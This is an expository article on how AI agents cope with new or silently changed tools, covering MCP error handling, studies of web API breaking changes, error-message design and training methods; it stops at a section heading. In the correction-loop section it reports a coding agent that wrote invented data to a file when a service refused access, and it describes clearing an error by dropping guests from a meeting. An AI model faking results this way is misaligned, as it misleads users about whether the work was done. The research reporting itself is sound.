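# How language models learn unfamiliar or silently changed tools through trial calls and error messages

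## Tools, their descriptions and the ways they can disagree

A language model produces only text. To book a meeting or change a customer's record, it needs a surrounding program that runs functions for it. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing the function's name and arguments. An agent is a model that works through a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Many tools depend on web services that other people run and change when they choose, so agents often encounter tools that they have never used or that no longer work as they used to.

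An agent can learn how a tool behaves the way a programmer with poor documentation does, by making a call, reading the error, adjusting the call and checking what it did. A call made for this purpose is a trial call. How much the agent learns depends heavily on what the tool returns, which can range from a precise error message to confirmation of an action the tool never performed.

### A tool call, step by step

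The running example is a calendar tool that Xu, Yin and colleagues built for an experiment on outdated tool knowledge in *Experience Rot* (2026). A user asks the agent to schedule a one-hour meeting called "Security Review" with Grace and Erin.

1. The client, which is the program around the model, places a description of each tool in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. For the calendar the description consists of the name `calendar_create_event`, a line of plain English and a list of arguments with their types.
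2. The model writes a call: the tool's name and a value for each argument, with the two addresses in the field for participants. So far nothing has happened to any calendar.
3. The client sends the call to the server, the program that runs the tool. The server does the work, or fails to, and returns a response.
4. The client adds the response to the context. The model reads the whole text again, its own call included, and writes either another call or a reply to the user.

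The model receives only the text that the server's developer chose to return, not the calendar itself. If that text is just "accepted", someone has to read the event back to find out whether Grace and Erin are on the invitation.

An application programming interface (API) is the set of calls that one program accepts from another, together with the rules for their arguments and responses. A web API takes those calls over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. According to *Building Protocols with HTTP* (Nottingham, 2022), developers build on HTTP partly because it is familiar and ready-made software is available for it.

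JSON is a text format for structured data. A JSON object is a collection of named fields, each with a value. A JSON schema is a machine-readable list of the fields an object may or must have, with their types and allowed values. A program can check a call against the schema without any information about the call's purpose.

An HTTP status code is a three-digit number in the server's response that indicates the result of the request. MDN's *HTTP response status codes*, a reference page for web developers, sorts the codes into five classes. Three of them matter here: success (200 to 299), client error (400 to 499) and server error (500 to 599).

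The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that defines how a server lists its tools and how an application lets a model call them. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and the current version dates from July 2026.

MCP is a convenient standard to use as an example because its text is public and it is widely used. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a tool definition has a name, a human-readable description and an input schema. It may also have an output schema, which fixes the form of the result. Other ways of connecting models to functions use much the same parts.

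The same page divides errors into two groups. A protocol error is an unknown tool name, a malformed request or a fault in the server. A tool execution error is a failure inside the tool, such as a date in the wrong format, and is returned in an ordinary result with a field called `isError` set to true. Clients *should* pass tool execution errors to the model and *may* pass on protocol errors. The documentation of the project's TypeScript software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes a protocol error more bluntly as one "the model never sees". An explicit error, meaning a response that reports that the call failed, may therefore never reach the model that made the mistake, in which case the model can't learn from it. The protocol's maintainers narrowed this gap by accepting a proposal, Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, to put errors about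 bad arguments into the model's context so that it can correct its call.

Nottingham advises that HTTP status codes carry only generic meaning and that anything specific to an application belongs in the content of the message. A code of 200 therefore applies to the request and gives no information about, for example, the participants of a meeting. HTTP also has a code, 202 Accepted, for a request that the server has accepted but may never act on.

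### Two ways of learning

A model can learn a fact about a tool in context or through training, and the two differ in how long the fact lasts. When a model learns in context, text it has just read changes its behavior without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. If an error message names the field `guests`, the model can use `guests` from the next call onwards. It loses this knowledge when the conversation ends, unless a program saves the text and shows it to the model again.

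Training a model to use tools changes its weights. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early work, divides this training into learning from demonstrations, where the model imitates recorded examples of tool use, and learning from feedback, where it learns from the results of its own attempts or people's judgements of them. The model retains what it learns in every later conversation, which is an advantage only while the tool stays the same. If a tool is renamed after training, the old name remains in the weights, and a developer cannot delete it the way they would delete a line from a notes file.

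Models mostly learn from trial calls by the first route. Developers can also collect trial calls and train on them, which is the second route. What a model learns that way lasts longer but takes longer to correct.

### Belief, description and deployed behaviour

Suppose the calendar service renames its participant field from `attendees` to `guests`. Whether the agent can handle the change depends on three things that people easily confuse.

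The model's belief about a tool is what it takes for granted when it calls the tool. For example, a model that writes `attendees` acts as though the tool has a field of that name. The word "belief" here implies nothing about an inner life. These beliefs come from training, earlier calls in the same conversation, saved notes, or the tool's description.

The description is what the model can read about the tool: the name, text and schema the client shows it, plus any documentation it can look up.

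The deployed behaviour is what the running service does with a call. It can differ from the tool's description and, because it includes bugs, from what the service's developers intended.

Any two of the model's belief, the tool's description and the service's actual behavior can disagree. In Xu and colleagues' calendar, the description was always up to date and listed `guests`, but the model's belief was old. An agent in that position can correct itself by reading the description. In the opposite case, the model follows the description, but the description still lists `attendees` after the service has changed. Reading more carefully doesn't help there, so the agent has to learn from the service itself, through an error or by looking at the stored event. A description can also be correct but incomplete. "Priority is an integer from 1 to 4" is true whether 1 or 4 is the most urgent.

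A tool's description can lag behind the service even when everyone follows the rules. An MCP client may keep a copy of the tool list for as long as the server suggests, a period that the specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), calls "a freshness hint, not a guarantee". In the page's example, the period is five minutes. A client that fetched the list at 10:00 may therefore still show the model the old name `attendees` at 10:04, although the rename went live at 10:01. Some servers can send a notice when their list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. A client may also fetch the list again early if a call fails unexpectedly, so even a poorly worded error can prompt an update.

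Delays are longer when an MCP server wraps a web API that another company runs. If that company renames a field, the wrapper's tool list doesn't change, so the server sends no notice, and the old description remains until somebody edits the wrapper. Nottingham observes that clients and servers of widely used web APIs evolve at different paces. A wrapper between them adds a third component to keep in sync.

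### One calendar, two servers

The rename from `attendees` to `guests` is a breaking change, meaning that a call that used to work now fails or does something else. What the agent notices depends on the server, so this section compares two versions of the calendar server.

The strict server rejects a call that contains `attendees` and returns an error naming the unknown field. The lenient server ignores the field, stores "Security Review" without participants and returns "accepted". Xu and colleagues built only the lenient server. The strict one is included here for contrast. They mention rejecting unknown fields as a remedy but did not test it.

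The difference between the two can come down to one line of the schema. According to the JSON Schema reference page *object*, an object with extra fields is valid by default. The check rejects unlisted fields only if the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, but a server with the default setting can validate the old call correctly and still let it through. Marking `guests` as required could also catch the mistake, because a call without that field would then be invalid. But a calendar can hardly require guests, since people also book time for themselves.

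On the lenient server, the rename is a silent change, meaning that the caller receives neither a notice nor an error. Each call in the old form then ends in a silent failure, in which the response looks like success but the service has not done what the caller meant. On the strict server, the same rename stops being silent when the first call in the old form returns an error. Whether a change is silent therefore depends on how the server treats old calls as well as on what its developers changed.

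### Which mismatches produce an error

A tool can differ from what an agent expects in ways other than renaming. The table sorts the common mismatches by whether they normally produce an explicit error.

| Mismatch | Calendar example | Does an explicit error normally follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool never seen before | The agent has the description and no record of use | Only if a call breaks a rule that the server checks |
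| Renamed field | `attendees` becomes `guests` | Yes on the strict server, no on the lenient one |
| Changed structure | `end_time` gives way to `duration_minutes` | Yes if the new part is required or a type no longer fits; otherwise it depends on the server, as with a rename |
| Retired tool | `calendar_create_event` no longer exists | Yes, though the client may not show it to the model |
| Value with a new meaning | Weekday 0 was Monday and is now Sunday | No |
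| Temporary fault | The calendar is overloaded for ten minutes | Yes |

Even when a tool hasn't changed, a model new to it can be misled by expectations from similar tools. Python's `date.weekday()` counts Monday as 0, while JavaScript's `getDay()` counts Sunday as 0. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement within a single product, the task manager Todoist. Across its API reference and two MCP servers for it, the highest priority is 1 in some places and 4 in others. A model that guesses the wrong convention still sends a valid call.

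A changed structure can cause errors that are harder to notice than those from a renamed field, because the tool fills in missing values with defaults. In Xu and colleagues' calendar, an event without a stated length lasts 30 minutes. If an agent sends the old `end_time` for a one-hour meeting, the calendar books a half-hour meeting and returns the usual "accepted".

Calling a retired tool normally produces an error. An MCP server returns a protocol error for an unknown tool, and a web API can return the status code 410 Gone. MDN's *410 Gone* reserves that code for removals that are likely to be permanent and recommends 404 when the owner doesn't know whether the removal is permanent. A 404 alone is therefore poor evidence that a tool has been retired, since a moved tool or a mistyped address can also produce one.

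A change to a parameter's values is easier to detect when the symbols change than when only their meaning does. If the priorities `urgent` to `low` become `p0` to `p3`, a server that enforces a schema listing the allowed values will reject the old ones. If the unit of a duration changes from minutes to seconds, 60 is still valid, but a meeting meant to last an hour lasts one minute. Type and range checks can't catch this, because the call is well formed under both readings. An output schema can't catch it either, because the response "accepted" has the right form whatever the server stored.

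The table includes temporary faults mainly because agents can mistake them for something else. During such a fault, the agent's belief, the tool's description and its normal behaviour still agree, and the right response is to send the same call again later. The usual status code is 503, and the server can add a header specifying when to retry, according to http.dev's *503 Service Unavailable*. An agent that mistakes the outage for a change may rewrite a correct call. Agents can also mistake a rename for an outage and repeat a call that can never work again.

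A change to a tool generally causes an error when it affects something the server checks, such as names, types, required fields or lists of allowed values. Changes in meaning pass these checks, and on a server that checks little, most other changes do too.

### Exploring before a task and adapting during it

An agent can make trial calls during a task or beforehand, when no user is waiting for a result. Exploring beforehand lets it choose calls for what they reveal. For example, it can create an event called "Test" on a spare calendar with its own address under `guests`, fetch the event to see what the service stored, and then delete it. A probe is a trial call that the agent chooses because rival hypotheses predict different results. It might create a task with priority 1 to see whether the service shows it as the highest or lowest priority. The agent's findings can be used in notes, a better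 tool description or training data.

Adapting happens during a real task, so each call has two purposes, such as adding a meeting to the calendar and finding out why the last attempt failed. Because the calls act on real data, every guess may have a side effect, which is a lasting result outside the conversation, such as an invitation in Grace's inbox. It therefore matters whether the agent can safely repeat or undo a call.

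However much an agent explores a tool in advance, the tool may change the next day. A record of successful use that a later change has made wrong is out-of-date experience, and nothing in the record marks it as such. To adapt, the agent first needs a sign that something is wrong. The strict server provides this sign automatically. On the lenient server, the agent gets one only if it does a read-back, which means reading the stored event after the write and comparing it with the request. An agent that has just read "accepted" has no obvious reason to do this.

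## How often web interfaces change and how much notice they give

Whether an agent should expect a tool to have changed since its last use depends on how often the underlying services change and how much warning their owners give. Software engineers studied both questions well before language models called tools, and found that breaking changes are common and formal warnings are rare. The rates they report differ widely, mostly because they count different things. None of the large counts includes changes in behaviour that leave the written description unchanged.

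The problem is worse for web APIs than for ordinary software libraries. A programmer who dislikes the new version of a library can keep using the old one, but Li, Xiong and colleagues point out in *How Does Web Service API Evolution Affect Clients?* (2013) that users of a web API often can't, because the provider controls whether the old version stays available. In *Web API Fragility* (2014), Espinha, Zaidman and Gross report from their own earlier work that some providers give developers as little as four months to move to a new version.

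### Comparing successive descriptions

Most of the large counts of interface changes use OpenAPI documents, which are machine-readable descriptions of web APIs. Each document lists an API's operations, the parameters each operation takes and the responses it returns. An operation is one kind of request at one address, such as `POST /calendars`. When developers keep the document in a public repository, researchers can fetch every past version and use a program to list the differences.

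Serbout and Pautasso (2024), in *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, classified changes to 3,075 APIs with histories on GitHub between 2015 and January 2024. They classed 96 types of change as breaking and 66 as harmless. Another 33 types were undecidable because their effect depends on how strict the client and server are. For example, a new field in a response only breaks a client that rejects fields it doesn't recognise. Of the 506,273 changes they found, 30% were breaking, 36% harmless and 34% undecidable. About half of the releases and 70% of the APIs had at least one breaking change. The share of APIs rises to 81% if every undecidable change counts as breaking.

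*A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) used October 2019 data from APIs.guru, a public directory of OpenAPI documents, which held several stable versions for each of 212 APIs, 1,068 in all. The study counted a version as breaking if it changed or removed an operation, a request parameter or part of a response, and found 251 such versions from 133 APIs. That is roughly 29% of new versions and 63% of APIs.

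Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022), in *To deprecate or to simply drop operations?*, studied a much larger sample but looked only for operations that had been removed. They collected 41,627 API histories from GitHub between December 2020 and December 2021. About a quarter of the APIs had removed at least one operation, but 83% of individual operations were never removed or marked for removal in the recorded history.

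Many of these removals may never have affected anyone. Half of the operations that went straight from creation to removal lasted less than ten days, and developers later restored 11% of what they had removed. That looks more like people editing a draft than a company shutting down a service. Di Lauro and colleagues did not separate APIs still under development from those in production, but they suggest doing so.

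### Why the rates differ

Document comparisons give a rate of breaking changes per change, per release or per API. To find out how often a service breaks over time, researchers have to ask the people who run it. For *Microservice API Evolution in Practice*, Lercher, Glock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 developers, architects and managers at 11 companies that build systems out of many small services. They report that these teams introduce breaking changes quarterly to half-yearly, apart from urgent fixes and migrations. They left out one person who had not yet made a breaking change and used no outside APIs, so the rate describes teams that make breaking changes. Espinha and colleagues heard a wider range from three developers. One team had breaking changes every two months, while the developer of the Dutch railway app reported none in four years.

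| Study | Sample | What counts as breaking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasmin and colleagues | 212 APIs with several versions, 2019 | A changed or removed operation, parameter or part of a response | About 29% of new versions, 63% of APIs |
| Di Lauro and colleagues | 41,627 API histories, collected 2020–2021 | A removed operation | About 25% of APIs |
| Serbout and Pautasso | 3,075 APIs that released new versions, 2015–2024 | Any of 96 types of change | About half of releases, 70% of APIs |
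| Lercher and colleagues | 17 practitioners | What the practitioner regards as breaking | Every three to six months |
| Espinha and colleagues | 48 Android apps, 2014 | An altered response that crashes the app | 10 apps crashed when fields were missing |

Estimates of how often APIs break depend heavily on the unit counted. In Serbout and Pautasso's data, the median minor upgrade had no breaking changes and the average had nine, but one minor release had 2,508. A total count therefore mostly reflects a few releases with very many breaking changes. A rate per API has a different bias, because older APIs have had more chances to break something.

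The choice of sample matters as much. Serbout and Pautasso found 14,489 APIs that met their other conditions, then dropped the 11,414 that had never changed their version number. Of the APIs they kept, 70% had a known breaking release, which is 15% of all 14,489. Some of the dropped APIs may have changed their interface without changing the number, which is worse for a caller than a badly numbered release.

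Even closely related studies disagree on whether breaking changes outnumber non-breaking ones. In her 2025 doctoral thesis, Serbout reports that breaking changes occur 2.44 times as often, but in the 2024 paper they are less common than non-breaking changes. Counting every undecidable change as breaking would raise the paper's ratio of breaking to non-breaking changes to only about 1.8, so the sample or the classification must also differ.

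The interview figure is probably the most useful for someone running an agent, though it comes from few people. An agent that depends on ten services, each breaking two to four times a year, would face a breaking change every nine to eighteen days. Many of these changes would never affect it, because 13 of the 17 interviewees keep several versions running at once, so old calls can still use the old version.

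### How many changes come without notice

Deprecating part of an API means marking it as something callers should stop using, while it still works. The usual advice is to deprecate first and remove later. Yasmin and colleagues found that for 219 of the 251 breaking versions (87%), the previous version contained no deprecation mark. They counted a mark on any part of the API, even if a different part changed, so this figure may understate how often changes came without warning. However, 102 of the 133 APIs belong to Microsoft's cloud service Azure, so the figure reflects one company's habits more than those of the web as a whole.

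Di Lauro and colleagues matched deprecation marks to individual operations and found even fewer warnings. Of 67,577 removed operations, only 466 (0.7%) had been marked as deprecated first. Only 5% of the operations with an explicit mark had disappeared by the end of the record, so a client that avoided every marked operation would mostly avoid ones that still worked.

A missing mark doesn't prove that nobody gave notice. Providers also email customers, but Yasmin and colleagues excluded email because they couldn't see it. Most of the people Lercher and colleagues interviewed discuss planned changes with the teams that depend on their interfaces. An agent isn't on the mailing list, so an email helps it only if somebody updates its tool descriptions or instructions.

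An unannounced change is also not necessarily silent, because an old call may return an error, as it normally does when an operation has been removed. But in Serbout and Pautasso's data, about two thirds of the occurrences of the 14 most frequent types of breaking change affect what the service returns. The server accepts the same request as before but sends a response in a different form.

The effect of a change depends on the client. Espinha and colleagues simulated changes by intercepting and altering the responses to 48 popular Android apps. Extra fields caused no problems, but changed data types crashed three apps and missing fields crashed ten. A language model reads the response as text, so it would probably cope with a number that has become a string, but a missing field could still mislead it. Serbout and Pautasso count the removal of an *optional* response field as harmless, and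 it is the second most frequent change in that group, with 34,172 occurrences. Some of these removals may therefore break a client that relied on the field.

The largest gap concerns changes in behaviour. An OpenAPI document describes the structure of requests and responses. If the calendar starts counting weekdays from Sunday instead of Monday, the document can stay identical, and a program that compares versions reports no change. Lercher and colleagues give a changed time zone in a timestamp as an example from practice. Only five of their 17 interviewees treated such changes as potentially breaking. Some of the others changed behaviour on purpose to avoid changing the structure. When the interviewees consider a change compatible, they notify only the users who asked for it.

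So at least some teams knowingly make the kind of change that is hardest for an agent to notice, and their usual procedures give no warning of it. How often this happens is unknown. The 87% figure doesn't measure it, because it includes changes that produce a clear error and leaves out every change the description doesn't reflect.

### The means of notice

Version numbers are the most common way to signal a change. Under semantic versioning, which uses numbers such as 2.4.1, a developer raises the first number for an incompatible, or breaking, change (a major release), the second for a compatible addition (minor) and the third for a compatible bug fix (patch). Serbout and Pautasso (2023) found that 85% of 7,114 APIs consistently used numbers of this general form. In their 2024 data, however, 54% of major releases, 50% of minor releases and 51% of patch releases contain a breaking change.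 Minor and patch upgrades are far more frequent than major ones, and together they contain 78% of all breaking changes, compared with 8% for major upgrades.

Of the 2,148 APIs that made a breaking change, 517 always raised the major version number when they did. (The paper puts the remainder at 1,970, but its own totals leave 1,631.) By contrast, all 17 of Lercher and colleagues' interviewees said that they raise the version when they break something. They may overstate how consistently they do this. They may also define breaking changes more narrowly, since a developer who doesn't think of a changed response type as breaking has no reason to raise the major number for it.

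A version number protects callers best when it is in the address, as in `/v1/events`, because old calls then keep reaching the old version for as long as the provider runs it. Only 16 of the 48 apps that Espinha and colleagues studied used an API with any visible versioning. Even a correct version number doesn't show which field changed or when the old version will end.

Two HTTP headers can supply dates. A header is a line of information that accompanies a response, separate from its content. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical standards of the internet, described the Sunset header in RFC 8594 in 2019 and the Deprecation header in RFC 9745 in 2025. Suppose the calendar's owner wants callers to leave an old address from 1 October 2026 and plans to switch it off six months later. The responses from that address would carry these two lines:

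```
Deprecation: @1790812800
Sunset: Thu, 01 Apr 2027 00:00:00 GMT
```

The first value is a date written as seconds since the start of 1970. The call still works, and the warning arrives with the response, unlike a notice on a web page. But the headers apply to an address, not a single field, so they are poorly suited to the rename of `attendees` to `guests`. They don't name a replacement, although the server can add a link to a page that does. A caller that doesn't use the service during the six months never receives them. And a program that wraps the API as a tool usually passes on the content of the response and discards the headers, so the model can't react to them.

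Yasmin and colleagues found that only three of 219 APIs with something deprecated signalled it in the response itself. The issue tracker Jira used its own header, the server-management system Kubernetes used an older general-purpose warning header, and a basketball statistics service put a message in its 404 errors. The count predates RFC 9745, so it doesn't measure how many providers have since adopted the Deprecation header.

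Changelogs and release notes can give the reason for a change, an example and a replacement. In the same sample, 57 of the 219 APIs used release notes, changelogs or similar pages to announce deprecations. Within the API descriptions, 73 APIs never named a replacement and 214 never gave a removal time. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) covers 11 changelog entries from the note-taking service Notion and the payment company Stripe, dated 2022 to 2026. Six concerned documentation, examples or parameters, three added or merged neighbouring operations, and two restructured the interface more deeply. Eleven entries are far too few to estimate a rate, and a changelog contains only what its author thought worth announcing. For a changelog to help, someone also has to read it and connect the entry to a particular tool.

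MCP's notice of a changed tool list, `notifications/tools/list_changed`, doesn't specify which tool changed or how. The client has to fetch the whole list again, and finding the difference requires comparing it with the old list. The model's context may then contain a correct description alongside the model's own earlier calls in the old form, with nothing marking those calls as obsolete. The server sends no notice when only the web API behind a wrapper has changed.

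### A removed field at Stripe

Stripe is known for careful versioning, so it shows what can go wrong even when a provider gives good notice. Stripe names its API versions by date and assigns each account the version current at the account's first call. Later calls use that version until a developer upgrades the account or names another version in the `Stripe-Version` header.

In Stripe's API, a PaymentIntent records an effort to collect one payment from a customer. It used to contain a `charges` field, which listed the attempts to charge the customer, with their details. In its changelog for version 2022-11-15, Stripe announced that it had removed this field and named `latest_charge` as the replacement. By default, the new field holds only the ID of the most recent charge.

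A program that checks `charges` in a PaymentIntent to see whether the customer has paid would have kept working when Stripe published the new version. Its account was still on an older version, so its requests still returned `charges`. The program breaks when a developer upgrades the account, perhaps years later. Updating Stripe's client library can also break it, because newer releases of several of these libraries send their own API version with each call.

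After the upgrade, the request is still valid, and the server returns a success code and a PaymentIntent without `charges`. An ordinary program that reads the first item of the missing list will probably crash, which makes the problem easy to notice. An agent working from a saved note to check `charges` for a payment gets a response that looks complete but contains no charges. It might conclude that the customer hasn't paid and try to collect the money again. The agent could avoid this mistake by checking `latest_charge` and the status field, which reads `succeeded`, in the same response.

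The developer had a dated announcement, a named replacement and control over the timing, but the agent gets none of these unless the developer also corrects its note. The call produces no error either. A wrapper's author can prevent this by sending a fixed `Stripe-Version` with every call and changing that version only when they also update the tool's description.

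## What an error message tells a model

When the strict calendar server rejects a call that contains `attendees`, the error is the agent's first evidence that something has changed. The error is more useful when it rules out more explanations for the rejection.

### Four responses to the same mistake

Suppose the agent sends six arguments: `title`, `date`, `start_time`, `duration_minutes`, `location` and `attendees`. Only `attendees` is wrong, and the server rejects the call before storing anything. The table shows how many more calls the agent may need if it changes one argument at a time. That number depends on how many plausible repairs it can generate for each argument.

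| Response | What the agent still doesn't know | Calls at worst, one repair per argument | Calls at worst, three repairs per argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the status code 400 | Which argument is wrong and how to fix it | 6 | 18 |
| `attendees` is an unknown field | The new name | 1 | 3 |
| The same, with a list of accepted fields | Which listed field replaces it | 1 | 1, if only one candidate is on the list |
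| `attendees` is now `guests` | Nothing | 1 | 1 |

A bare 400 error at least suggests that the request is at fault and the server isn't down. An agent trying to book a meeting could find the faulty argument faster by leaving out one optional argument at a time until a call succeeds. But if the faulty argument is the attendee list, the successful call books the meeting without inviting anyone.

The counts are for a call with a single mistake. Many servers report only the first problem they find, and with those servers a model needs one call per mistake even if every error message is perfect.

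Results are mixed on how much the extra detail helps. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites a test in which feedback listing the valid alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. It also cites work on database queries in which the database's raw errors did about as well as messages based on its schema.

### When the content matters

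*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment that helps explain the disagreement. Xu and Wu replayed benchmark tasks up to a certain call, made that call fail, returned one of six error texts, and let the agent continue from the same saved state. They tested five OpenAI models on 168 such scenarios, covering seven types of failure. An agent counted as recovered if every service ended the turn in the state that the correct calls would have produced. The table gives average recovery in percent for five of the seven types.

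| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a usable repair | Cause and a step the agent can't take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 81 |
| Missing required field | 86 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Expired credentials | 61 | 82 | 84 | 45 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 88 | 8 |

In the first two rows, the wording of the error message made almost no difference. The mistake was visible in the agent's own call, for example "40 gallons" where the tool takes a number. The tools hadn't changed, so the agent could presumably find the right form in their descriptions. An agent can't do that when the tool has changed but the description still lists `attendees`. The ranking of messages probably matters most in that case, which the experiment didn't include.

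In the rate-limit row, stating the true cause reduced recovery from 59% to 5%. Agents that read "Operation failed." often tried again, and in this experiment the repeated call succeeded at once. Agents that were told about the limit mostly stopped. Xu and Wu point out that this matches how HTTP defines such a response. The agents also had no clock to time a wait, so the low score isn't clearly a mistake on their part.

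Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Nearly all the messages give a cause, but only 949 include a suggested next step. About half of those suggestions depend on something the server can't detect, such as whether the caller has a terminal.

### The correction loop and its failures

An agent corrects itself by repeatedly diagnosing the error from a failed call and revising the call. Agents that do this well finish more tasks. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 recorded runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. The gap likely overstates the effect of recovery, because easy tasks probably also produce errors that are easy to fix.

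**Repeating the same call.** The simplest failure is to send the rejected call again unchanged. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this tendency in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The measure compares the probability of a call before and after the model sees it fail:

```
G = log P(call | context) − log P(call | context + call + error)
```

G is positive when an error message makes the failed call less likely, as it should. G was negative for all six models. When the models chose among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

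To find out why models repeat failed calls, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no result. The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying the earlier call. Telling them not to repeat it therefore didn't help. Deleting the failed call made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

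The study covers only very small models, but larger ones also get stuck repeating calls. According to *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks on two benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Grok 4.6 had to look up an order's status. It tried to authenticate the customer 18 times with the same PIN, and the server rejected every attempt. During these attempts it fetched the order status, which was all the task required, but it kept asking the user for credentials until time ran out.

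An agent that changes several arguments at once has trouble learning from the result. Suppose it responds to the calendar's error by renaming `attendees`, rewriting the date and dropping the location. If the call succeeds, the agent doesn't know which change mattered, and any note it saves will include two needless rules. If the call fails, the rename may have been right and the new date wrong. To find out, the agent needs an error message that names the field rather than a bare 400.

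Woo and colleagues gave six open models temporary errors, such as dropped connections and rate limits, in the tool's result, where errors usually appear. The models should have repeated the call, but five of the six did so in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed exchange and restated the error in the user's message, those five almost always acted correctly. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, had done well with the original placement, but after this change it kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers kept the failed exchange and added a new user message with the error and a sentence of advice. The same information can therefore lead a model to act differently depending on where the client puts it.

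These tests used tools that only read data. When a tool writes data, the server may have made changes even though the call timed out. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) found that agents caused far fewer duplicate actions when they checked the outcome before retrying.

An agent can make an error disappear without completing the task. If it deletes `attendees` to clear the strict server's error, it books a meeting with no guests, the same result as with the lenient server. Woo and colleagues saw a cruder version of this in a small test with a coding agent, which had to fetch data from a service and write it to a file. When the service refused access, the agent wrote a file of invented data in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with another, though there were only six tasks per model. When the error came with a note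 saying that it couldn't be fixed and that the user should be told, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs.

### Training models on the results of their calls

Early work trained models on whether a call helped, without teaching them to read errors. *Making Language Models Better Tool Learners with Execution Feedback* (Qiao, Gui and colleagues, 2023) introduced a two-stage method called TRICE. An untrained model first answered questions, and ChatGPT wrote a suitable tool call for each one it got wrong. The model then learned to imitate this data, calling a tool only when it couldn't answer directly.

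In TRICE's second stage, the model learned to rank several answers to each question. An answer scored highest if it was correct and used a tool exactly when the reference answer did. The tools were a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering model and a translator. Vicuna-7B averaged 46.9% across eight datasets, compared with 38.7% when it was trained to always use a tool. TRICE taught models when to call a tool, but its "execution feedback" was a score, so the model had no error message to interpret and no second attempt.

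Later methods often use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times. Training makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails in the same way, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that task.

In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turn failed tool calls into new training exercises. They add the failed call and an error message to the context and let the model try again several times from there. Attempts that recover score higher than those that don't, and the model learns from the difference. A second model, trained on about 2,000 examples, writes most of the error messages after seeing both the failed call and the correct one.

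On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-8B solved 42.75% of tasks after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. The model's rate of recovery from errors rose by 5.7 percentage points. Fission-GRPO kept its advantage when both methods had the same number of training updates.

The researchers also repeated the training with one generic message for every error. Across three model sizes, this version scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than GRPO, and specific messages added another 2.6 to 3.6 points. Part of that further gain may come from how much the specific messages reveal. The paper gives "parameter status expects value OPEN" as an example of a message that doesn't reveal the answer, but it tells the agent which value to use. That message belongs near the top of the ranking above, and many real servers return less information.

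*ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how to reduce wasted trial calls without losing the ones that an unfamiliar tool requires. It compares GRPO with MatchTIR, which rewards calls for matching a reference solution. Models trained with MatchTIR made far fewer calls but solved fewer tasks with unfamiliar apps, apparently because they had also learned not to explore.

Their own method starts from the model's internal representation of each call, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction. After ordinary GRPO, calls to the same app pointed in similar directions even when they did different things, while searching on Amazon and searching on Spotify lay far apart. ToolCompass adds a training goal that groups calls by function instead. Another model first sorts the training tools into classes such as searching, creating and deleting. The probability that a call with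 direction *z* belongs to class *k* is then

```
p(k | z) = exp(μ_k · z / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / τ)
```

where μ_k is a running average direction for class *k* and τ controls how sharply the classes differ. Training raises this probability for the right class and pushes the classes apart. The hope is that a model facing an unknown shop will try its search function first if searching worked elsewhere.

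The main test used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with Amazon and Gmail left out of training. The results below are for the 417 tasks that needed one of these two apps.

| Method | Success with Qwen3.5-4B (%) | Success with Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.83 | 61.15 |
| MatchTIR | 53.96 | 58.27 |
| LOOP, another reinforcement-learning method | 58.99 | 67.15 |
| ToolCompass | 64.75 | 70.02 |

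GPT-5.5 scored 63.07% on the same tasks without extra training. ToolCompass made 26.5 calls per task, compared with 31.6 for GRPO and 20.9 for MatchTIR. Unproductive trials fell from 12.8 with GRPO to 4.1 with ToolCompass, while useful ones rose from 10.5 to 12.6. A language model judged which trials were useful, so these counts are less reliable than the success rates.

In one task, the ToolCompass agent tried to order earbuds with made-up IDs for the payment card and address. It got an error for invalid IDs, looked up the real ones, and placed the order. The GRPO agent got the same error but used most of its remaining calls on unrelated pages.

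Results on a second benchmark, FTRL, are weaker evidence because only 32 of its tasks needed unfamiliar tools and the researchers used the test data to choose settings for all methods. In both benchmarks, the agent could read accurate descriptions of the new tools. So ToolCompass helps an agent choose which tool to try, but it has not been tested on a familiar tool whose description has become wrong.

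### Whether better models still need good messages
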